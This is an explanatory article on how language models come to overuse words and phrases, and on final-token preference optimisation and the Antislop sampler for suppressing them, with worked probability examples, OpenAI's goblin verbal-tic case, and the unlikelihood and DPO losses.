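# Localised preference optimisation for suppressing unwanted phrases in language models

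## How language models choose words and come to overuse some

Language models write by predicting what comes next, and they overuse certain words, names and turns of phrase. Localised preference optimisation trains a model out of these habits by changing its scores for the next token only at the points in a text where a habit begins. Training a model to avoid a phrase can make the rest of its writing worse. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced final-token preference optimisation (FTPO), which tries to avoid that damage by targeting the single token that begins an unwanted phrase.

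### From scores to words

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Catatonic", for instance, may split into "cat" and "atonic". The model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, from the text so far. The model's last matrix, the output layer (also called "lm_head" or "unembedding"), turns that state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the output layer, and the model uses that same row to compute the token's score in every text it writes.

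The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reference text, gives it in the form that includes temperature, a setting T by which the program divides all logits beforehand:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on one overused rhetorical figure, points out that the program cannot take a token back.

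Suppose a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model's vocabulary has only five tokens. The prompt and the names below follow an example by Paech and colleagues, but the logits are illustrative.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6.0 | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Nadia | 3.0 | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| Freya | 2.5 | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Isolde | 2.0 | 1.7% | 8.7% |
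| the | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The logit of "Elara" is 3 higher than that of "Nadia", so at T = 1 "Elara" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely. Their log-probabilities (the logarithms of their probabilities) also differ by 3. Training methods mostly work with log-probabilities because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The probabilities must add up to one, so if only the logit of "Elara" falls, the other four tokens, including "the", gain the probability it loses in proportion to what they already had.

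A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. High temperatures also make nonsensical tokens more likely, so many programs remove unlikely tokens before choosing one. Min-p sampling keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1 and T = 1, the cut-off in the example is 9.1% and only "Elara" survives. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, the cut-off drops to 6.4%, which lets the other three names through but still excludes "the". The result therefore depends on whether temperature or truncation comes first, and *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that the popular program llama.cpp truncates first by default. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed min-p, gives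 a similar example in which the top five tokens have 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and a setting of 0.1 leaves only the first. The cut-off is highest where the model gives one token a very high probability, as it does when it has a strong verbal habit.

### Fine-tuning and preference pairs

A model gets its weights, the numbers in its matrices, in stages. Pre-training adjusts the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example answers, and the task is still to predict the next token.

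Preference training uses preference pairs, which are training examples that mark one continuation of a text as better than another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the two continuations the chosen and rejected completions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to produce answers that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

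Reward on its own would pull the model anywhere that scores well. A standard restraint, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes as a crucial component of RLHF, is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the frozen copy from before training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

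If the reference model gives two tokens a 50% probability each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of the trained model's distribution P from the reference model's distribution Q is 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so we have to state the direction. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. The inner dimension they share is called the rank. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together have about 131,000, less than one per cent of that number. At rank 256, which Paech and colleagues chose, they have an eighth as many entries as the large matrix.

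### Collapse and reduced variety

Collapse is a severe loss of output quality after training, in which sentences stop making sense, spelling breaks down, or the model repeats itself endlessly. Paech and colleagues found that the worst-performing methods in their tests produced severe repetition, spelling and grammar errors, and incoherence.

The literature also uses the similar-sounding term "mode collapse" for a much milder problem, a lack of variety in a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures it by fitting small models to artificial languages whose true diversity is known, with 10,000 models per language. A model shows mode collapse if its outputs resemble each other more than the language's own sentences do, and is over-dispersed if they resemble each other less. Most of the models showed mode collapse, but some that had trained on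 very few samples were over-dispersed.

A model can have this fault and still write good sentences. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found a lighthouse in half of the 20,000 stories that models produced for their experiment. The story they print, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is about a lighthouse keeper named Elias and is fluent throughout. Someone who read only that story would have no reason to object. Because poor writing and lack of variety can occur separately, Paech and colleagues score them separately, with a writing-quality rubric for coherence and repetition and a set of word-diversity measures for variety.

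### The goblin case

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A technical article has to repeat its terms, so frequency alone is not enough to identify a tic, and a fair baseline is human writing with a similar purpose and audience. Tracing a tic to its cause is harder than identifying one, because developers seldom publish their reward signals or training data, and outsiders can do little more than compare finished models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception, tracing one word back through the company's own training.

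In November 2025, after users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

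Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and staff could now see where they were concentrated. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT was "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

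A playful prompt alone might explain part of that. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure does not show how strongly the reward favoured them, but training applies a reward repeatedly, so even a slight preference can add up if its direction rarely changes.

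The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond it. As mentions rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. This can happen because a model uses the same weights for all its personalities, and a system prompt changes only the text those weights operate on. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. Some rewarded outputs contained the tic, model outputs then served as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training taught the word directly, without any reward. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

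OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy personality. This caution seems right, since two curves that rise together may have a common cause. Later evidence does fit the explanation. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, as one would expect if the habit had by then entered the data.

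OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI relied on a prompt instruction in Codex instead. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a short command for removing it so that the model could mention the creatures freely.

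### What human raters reward

The goblins came from one misjudged reward. No comparable cause has been documented for the overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate", but the people who rate answers have long been suspected. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this suspicion in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

They first compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta: the base version and the "Instruct" version, whose further training includes DPO. Both continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, each cut off halfway. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the Instruct model's, an increase of over 8,300%. That percentage is uncertain, because 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences. The increase for "underscore", from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, is more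 reliable. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model did, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the human originals.

That comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, since the Instruct version also went through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the feedback process in a second step. They had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, threw out any version with a notorious word like "delve", and picked 30 pairs of about equal length in which one text had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South, where companies often hire raters, to say which text they preferred. After strict exclusions for inattention and haste, 4,039 ratings remained. In 52.4% of these, the rater preferred the text with more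 of the overused words.

This lead is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's "highly significant" implies. The main test treats all ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between texts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 0.5, an even split. By the paper's figures, the estimate of 0.524 is about one and a half standard errors above 0.5, which would not pass the usual threshold for significance. The richer text won only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have become conspicuous enough to put readers off, but say they would need more data to show it.

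Such a slight preference could produce heavy overuse if later training stages magnify it, and there is some reason to think they do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces the biases of preference models to their training data and concludes that standard RLHF magnifies subtle artefacts in that data. Raters' preference for familiar text adds to the effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) names this "typicality bias" as one of the reasons names such as Elara and Elias recur in stories from 20 models.

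Training after the base stage can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produces 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and Meta's tuned version produces none, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produces 10.62. The paper presents these figures as proof that RLHF determines how often a model uses em dashes, but GPT-4.1 differs from Llama in far more than its feedback.

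Some habits can arise without raters. Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse stories to examples in the data used after pre-training, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues put the number of these examples at 3,053 for one open model. *Artificial Epanorthosis* attributes the "not this, but that" construction both to web text full of advertising copy and to raters who then reward emphasis, but acknowledges that this is an inference from work on single words. Wu and colleagues still regard the mechanism for vocabulary in general as unsettled, and they found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

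### Why the favourite is hard to dislodge

Whatever its origin, an overused phrase is often the most probable continuation at the point where it starts. Sampling settings do little to change that. In the example of the princess, doubling the temperature still leaves "Elara" with a 64% probability, and it also makes every other word choice in the story more random.

Training has to change the logits themselves by a large amount. The logit for "Elara" is 3 higher than the logit for "Nadia", and closing that gap would only make the two names equally likely. For min-p at 0.1 to exclude "Elara", its logit must fall 2.3 below that of the new most likely name, a total swing of 5.3. Real training runs involve shifts of about this size. When Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with FTPO at its default settings, the logits of tokens that opened unwanted phrases fell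 by 3.93 on average and those of the alternatives rose by 1.23. Together, these changes divide the odds of the originally preferred token against an alternative by roughly 170. The same weights also produce the logits for everything else the model writes, and Paech and colleagues warn that adjustments this large can damage the model.

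## Finding overused phrases and the token that starts each one

Training a model to avoid overused phrases requires a list of patterns to suppress, called a banlist, and examples of where each pattern begins in the model's own writing. Paech and colleagues built a pipeline that produces both without human labelling. The model first writes stories from a set of prompts, and the pipeline compiles the banlist by comparing their wording with human writing. The model then answers the same prompts again, and a sampling program intervenes whenever a pattern on the banlist appears. Each intervention can supply one training example.

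### Counting against human writing

In the first round, the model writes 2,000 stories in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit. The choice of prompts determines which habits the training will remove, as Paech points out in *Auto-Antislop*, the guide to the pipeline's code. If the model wrote business letters instead, the list of overused phrases would be different.

The pipeline counts single words, bigrams (sequences of two words) and trigrams (sequences of three). Before counting the sequences it drops stop-words, which are very common words such as "a" and "against". The trigram "heart hammered ribs" therefore covers both "heart hammered against his ribs" and "heart hammered against her ribs". For each pattern p, Paech and colleagues compute the ratio

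$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{LLM}(p)}{f_{human}(p)}$$

where $f_{LLM}(p)$ is the pattern's frequency in the model's stories and $f_{human}(p)$ its frequency in human text. A ratio of 1 means that the model and people use the pattern equally often. The human frequencies of single words come from wordfreq, a software library by Robyn Speer. Those of bigrams and trigrams come from a collection of Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg.

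For Gemma 3 12B, the results include these:

| Pattern | Type | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| elara | word | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | word | 3,833 |
| shimmered | word | 2,882 |
| stammered | word | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | trigram | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | trigram | 731 |
| said voice devoid | trigram | 693 |
| felt profound sense | trigram | 550 |

To compare 67 models, Paech and colleagues also listed each one's 120 most overused words and 40 most overused bigrams and trigrams. A pattern had to appear in answers to at least three different prompts, which kept out, for example, a character's name from a single story. "Flickered" was on 66 of the 67 lists (98.5%), and "flicker" and "flickering" were each on more than 90%. The most widespread trigram, "voice barely whisper" (from "voice barely above a whisper"), was on 68.7%. Some of the overlap probably comes from the prompts.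 "Containment" and "addendum" were on about three quarters of the lists, and one would expect those words more in a mock case file than in stories generally.

Models from the same family had similar lists, while those of different families had less in common. Paech and colleagues therefore make a separate banlist for each model. Their 2,000-pattern banlist for Gemma has room for 1,000 words, 500 bigrams and 500 trigrams. Within those totals, they reserve space for 80 words, 200 bigrams and 200 trigrams that never occur in the human text. The ratio cannot rank these because its denominator would be zero. Users can add patterns or exempt words. Paech and colleagues recommend that a person check any list before production use, partly because an automatic list could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles.

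### Where the ratio misleads

Much of the high ratio for "Elara", 85,513, comes from the rarity of the name in human text. The larger word lists in Speer's *wordfreq* include words used as rarely as once per 100 million words. If "Elara" sits at that limit, the name makes up about one in 1,170 words of the model's stories. That is less than one mention per thousand-word story on average, and because a story about Elara would mention her many times, most of the 2,000 stories might not contain her at all. If people used the name twice per 100 million words, the same stories would give half the ratio.

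Common patterns have the opposite problem. A word that makes up one in every thousand words of human text cannot have a ratio above 1,000, even if the model writes nothing else. The "it's not X, it's Y" construction reaches a ratio of only 6.3 in some models, yet Paech and colleagues mention it alongside "Elara" as a mark of machine writing. Plain counts are a useful check here, because some repetition is clearly excessive even without a human baseline. One version of Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely whisper" 62 times across 96 writing prompts.

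Counts also help identify ratios based on small samples. In the sample output of *slop score*, a separate tool that reports similar ratios, the bigram "heavier like" has a ratio of 7,364 from five uses, while "flickered" has a ratio of 5,756 from 42 uses.

Genre distorts the ratios for single words too. For English, wordfreq combines text from Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, it discards the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. "Stammered" is far more common in novels than in encyclopaedias, so a human novelist would probably also get a high ratio for it. Discarding the highest frequency makes this worse, because for a storytelling word that frequency probably comes from books. The baseline for bigrams and trigrams has less of this problem because it is largely creative writing.

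Both baselines are also old, so an expression that people have taken up recently can be mistaken for one the model overuses. The wordfreq data end around 2021, and most of the Gutenberg books are much older. Newer baselines would be worse, because they would contain much more text from language models. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer explains that such text now fills the web and skews the counts, and doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021.

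Even a perfect ratio would measure only frequency, which is not exactly what bothers readers. *Antislop* uses the word "slop" for overused patterns, but *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) points out that people can perceive human writing as slop and don't perceive all model writing that way. In *Slop Guard*, Tramel (2026) describes checking a blog post written with an AI agent's help. The checker applied fixed rules, including limits on em dashes and on sentences of uniform length, and scored the post 100 out of 100. Tramel concluded that the checker was almost useless at catching what makes edited AI prose feel flat. A banlist has the same limitation, because it can contain only the kinds of pattern that someone has thought to count or write down.

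### Why banning the first token fails

Once the banlist exists, the simplest way to enforce it is to forbid tokens. Before sampling each token, the program subtracts 100 from the logits of all forbidden tokens, so they are almost never chosen. This works if the unwanted word is a single token. But banning "catatonic" by its first token, "cat", also blocks every other word that starts with that token. The problem is worse for phrases, because banning "voice barely above a whisper" in the same way would block the word "voice".

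Token banning does more damage as the list of banned patterns gets longer. Paech and colleagues found it unusable at 2,000 patterns. Sukino, who maintains a list of clichés for role-playing programs, warns that the list "will break the model and cause more harm than good" if a user's software can ban only single tokens.

Another simple remedy is to ask the model in the prompt to avoid certain words, but this has limited effect and can backfire because the request puts those words in the model's context. XTC ("exclude top choices") is a sampling method that removes the most probable tokens above a threshold, but the most probable token is often a good one. DRY ("don't repeat yourself") stops a model from repeating a sequence it has already used in the current text. It has no effect on a phrase that occurs once in each of a thousand stories, which is the kind of repetition Paech and colleagues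 want to remove.

### Going back to the first token

Unlike ordinary sampling, the Antislop Sampler can remove tokens it has already generated, so it can wait until a whole banned phrase appears before acting. As the model generates text, the sampler stores the tokens and the model's scores for the alternatives at each position, and keeps checking the text against the banlist.

Suppose the model writes "Her voice was barely above a whisper". At "voice" there is nothing to detect, because the sentence could still go anywhere. The match is complete only at "whisper". The program then returns to the position of "voice", throws away everything from there on, and lowers that token's probability:

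$$p_{new} = p_{old} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The ban strength s ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the token's probability stays the same. At 0.2 it falls to a hundredth of its former value, and at 1 to a ten-billionth, which amounts to a complete ban. Applying the formula is equivalent to subtracting about 23s from the token's logit. The program then applies min-p to the new probabilities and draws again. The sentence might now continue "Her hands were shaking". The sampler changes the logit of "voice" only at this position, so the word remains available everywhere else.

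Any ban strength below 1 gives a soft ban, which lets the pattern through where the model has no good alternative. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banlist, with a ban strength of 0.2 and a min-p setting of 0.1. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. The program detects the banned word, goes back and multiplies 0.99 by 0.01, which gives 0.0099. "Tapestry" is still the most likely token, so min-p excludes any token with less than a tenth of its probability, or 0.00099, and this rules out "Mural". The program therefore draws "Tapestry" again, and marks the position so that it doesn't keep going back there in a loop.

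The outcome would change with a stronger ban. If we consider only these two tokens and keep the other settings, the formula gives:

| Ban strength | "Tapestry" after the reduction | Min-p cut-off | Chance of drawing "Tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 0.000099 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 0.00005 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | 0.00005 | 0% |

At 0.4 or above, an essay on tapestries would probably start by discussing murals instead. Paech and colleagues still found 0.4 the best compromise in their test, in which some prompts required a story to contain a banned phrase exactly three times. The sampler allowed the phrases in those stories and still suppressed about 90% of banned patterns in ordinary writing. Explicitly asking for a phrase presumably makes the model assign it an even higher probability than it gave "Tapestry", so the phrase can survive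 a larger reduction.

If every remaining candidate at a position is also on the banlist or too unlikely, another optional setting makes the program relax the sampling filters one after another until it finds a replacement. This setting is off in the configuration for Gemma, so some banned patterns will remain.

Going back is slow because it can happen hundreds of times in one text. On an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, the sampler reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text takes about three times and 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Few users need such long lists, and the version they timed checks text only after generating a whole chunk, which wastes some of the work. Still, the sampler slows the generation of every text, whereas the model needs training only once and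 then runs at its normal speed.

### Patterns as long as a sentence

Counting words and trigrams does not reveal the "not X, but Y" construction, because X and Y are different every time. For patterns like this, the sampler accepts regular expressions (regexes), which users write by hand to describe a form of text while leaving parts of it open. Paech and colleagues publish five for this construction. One matches "not just", "not only" or a contraction such as "wasn't", followed by up to 100 characters, a full stop or similar mark, and a new clause that starts with "it", "they" or "you".

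A formula this loose would also match acceptable sentences, so the regexes contain long lists of exceptions. One regex, for example, excludes units of time, from seconds to years.

The program searches the whole text for these forms on each check. When it finds a match, it returns to the token containing the match's first character and draws again from the stored alternatives, as it does for a phrase. Paech and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that overuses the construction, and the sampler reduced the number of matches to zero. This shows that the sampler enforces the regexes, but the model could still produce versions of the construction that the five regexes don't cover.

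### Turning a backtrack into a training example

The sampler has to find the start of a phrase and a set of plausible alternatives in order to do its job, and this is also the information that final-token preference optimisation needs. Each time the program goes back, it can save what it has found as a training example with three parts. Paech and colleagues give this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
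| Prefix | A request for a story, followed by the model's answer so far: "Once upon a time, Princess" |
| Rejected token | "Elara" |
| Chosen tokens | "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya", "Isolde" |

The prefix includes the user's request and any formatting the model normally receives with it. It ends immediately before the unwanted phrase, and the example contains nothing that came after. Training will compare the rejected token with the chosen ones only at this position. Ordinary preference training usually compares complete answers that differ in many places, without marking which differences mattered.

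The chosen tokens are the candidates that pass two filters. Min-p removes those that are too unlikely to make sense, and a banlist check removes those that would start another unwanted pattern. Paech explains that the program discards the case if no candidates remain. The configuration for Gemma also drops every example with fewer than four chosen tokens.

The min-p setting strongly affects which tokens pass. In the earlier example with five tokens, "Nadia" becomes the most likely token once "Elara" is gone, with a probability of 4.5%. At a min-p setting of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.45%, so the three names pass and "the", with about 0.08%, does not. But the configuration for Gemma sets min-p to 0.01. If the program applies the filter after reducing the probability of "Elara", as it does in the tapestry example, the cut-off is only 0.045% and "the" would pass as well. Training would then favour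 "Princess the" over "Princess Elara". These probabilities are invented, and a real model may give "the" a far lower probability after "Princess", but a low threshold leaves more room for bad alternatives, while a high one would leave fewer examples with four chosen tokens.

A few patterns cause a large share of the backtracks, so without a correction the model would train repeatedly on "Elara" and rarely on less frequent ones. The pipeline therefore removes some examples of the most common violations and, less aggressively, some with the most common chosen tokens. It then trains on at most 12,000 examples. The pipeline can also repeat the procedure to catch phrases that become frequent once the original ones are gone.

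### Blaming the first token

Each training example treats the first token of the pattern as the mistake. For "Elara" this is reasonable if the whole name is one token, as it is in the example. If the model built the name from "El" and "ara", the rejected token would be "El", which might also start "Eleanor" and "Elizabeth". This is the "catatonic" problem again, but milder, because each training example concerns only one prefix, whereas a token ban applies everywhere.

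Half of the 2,000 entries on Gemma's banlist are single words, and the rest are bigrams and trigrams, many of which begin with a word that is harmless by itself. In "Her voice was barely above a whisper", the sampler goes back to "voice" only after "whisper" completes the cliché, but the training example leaves out everything after "Her". Training therefore lowers the score of "voice" at that point even when the sentence would have continued harmlessly, as in "Her voice carried across the lake". The pipeline collects no examples in which "voice" led to something good and should keep its score. How much this matters depends on how often "voice" leads to a banned phrase in such places. Little is lost by avoiding the word if it nearly always does, but if it does so one time in five, most of the sentences that training discourages were fine. Paech and colleagues do not report this share for any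 pattern.

One could instead penalise a later token in the phrase. The phrase repetition penalty described in *Advanced*, a help page for the story-writing service NovelAI, does this for sequences that keep recurring within a story. It leaves the first token unpenalised, penalises the second, and penalises each further token more strongly. This leaves "voice" alone and discourages what follows it. The disadvantage is that the model has fewer good alternatives later in the phrase. After "Her voice was barely above a", almost nothing except "whisper" makes sense, so a penalty there would force an odd ending or have no effect. At the start of the phrase the model still has several good options, and the training examples need at least four. Penalising an intermediate word such as "barely" might combine the advantages of both, since it comes after the harmless word but while the sentence can still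 continue in other ways. Paech and colleagues report no experiment with an intermediate position.

The assumption is weakest for patterns as long as a sentence. The documentation of *slop score* includes the example "The phone was not just a device-it was an extension of its owner." The match begins at "not", so a training example made from this sentence would have the prefix "The phone was" and the rejected token "not". But "not" is also a reasonable continuation of that prefix, as in "The phone was not charged." The second half of the original sentence makes it a cliché, but that half begins about five tokens after "not" and is missing from the training example. Enough examples of this kind could teach a model to avoid plain negation. It is not known whether this happens in practice, because Paech and colleagues tested the regexes only with the sampler, and the configuration for Gemma's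 2,000-pattern banlist leaves them switched off.

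## The pairwise preference loss applied to a single token

Each training example from the sampler contains a prefix, one rejected token and several chosen tokens. The training program learns from it by trying to reduce a loss, which is a number computed from the model's scores. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Two losses can both penalise the rejected token but affect the rest of the vocabulary very differently.

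Four tokens with invented logits are enough to show this:

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5.0 | 78.9% |
| Chosen A | 3.0 | 10.7% |
| Chosen B | 2.5 | 6.5% |
| Unrelated | 2.0 | 3.9% |

The unrelated token is neither chosen nor rejected, and ideally training would leave it alone. All calculations with these tokens are derivations that treat each logit as a number training can adjust separately. In a real model the logits come from shared weights, so a training step that changes one usually changes others too.

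### Unlikelihood training

An early way to train against unwanted tokens was to penalise their probability directly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used this approach on models that repeated themselves. When their baseline model continued Wikipedia articles by always taking the most probable next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss for a rejected token r with probability $p_r$ is

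$$-\log(1 - p_r)$$

This term is zero when the token has no chance of appearing, and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1. The total loss is this term multiplied by a strength α, plus the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_t$, which favours the token t that comes next in the training text.

The first stage of training penalised every word that had already occurred in the text, except the correct next one, and repeats fell to 28.3%. The second stage ran 1,500 further updates, about half of which penalised words that the model had repeated in its own continuations. This reduced repeats to 5.8%, and the final model predicted human text only slightly worse than the baseline.

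Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method to overused words in chat. They scale the penalty for each token c by

$$p_{model}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{model}(c)}{p_{human}(c)}$$

where the two terms are the token's frequencies in the model's text and in human text. The fraction is the same ratio that Paech and colleagues use to build a banlist, but multiplying its logarithm by the model's frequency shifts attention to common words. If "Elara" makes up one in 1,170 words and has a ratio of 85,513, its penalty weight is about 0.010. A word that makes up 1% of human text and 2% of the model's has a ratio of only 2 but a weight of 0.014. In a test on casual conversation, this training reduced the share of the commonest tokens by nine percentage points, to the human level, and raised the share of rare tokens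 by three, at a small cost in accuracy.

The drawback for phrase suppression is what happens to the other tokens. One gradient step on the unlikelihood loss lowers the rejected logit by an amount proportional to $p_r$ and raises every other logit i in proportion to $p_r\,p_i/(1-p_r)$. In the four-token example, the pushes on the logits, before the program multiplies them by its step size, are:

| Loss | Rejected | Chosen A | Chosen B | Unrelated |
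|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood alone | −0.79 | +0.40 | +0.24 | +0.15 |
| Unlikelihood plus ordinary loss for A, α = 1 | −1.58 | +1.29 | +0.18 | +0.11 |

Welleck and colleagues show that with α = 1 the combined likelihood and unlikelihood loss pushes up every other token once the rejected token's probability exceeds 50%. The first token of an overused phrase can easily exceed that level, so this side effect appears where suppression is most needed. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also criticises unlikelihood training for promoting irrelevant tokens, and proposes a loss that contrasts tokens with each other and leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. Direct preference optimisation also leaves irrelevant tokens unchanged when the two continuations are single tokens.

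### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF. If π is the model's probability for a whole answer and $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model's, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from $\pi_{ref}$. The setting β fixes the price of moving away. For any reward r, the best possible model is

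$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt x. But we can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

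The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. What remains is a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one answer, written entirely in terms of the language model. Training the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

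$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Its gradient shows what training does at each step. If $\hat r(x,y)$ stands for $\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x))$, the reward implied by the model's own change, then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

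The term in square brackets sets the direction of the step, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the rejected answer has the higher implied reward, and shrinks as the preferred answer's implied reward exceeds the rejected answer's by a wider margin.

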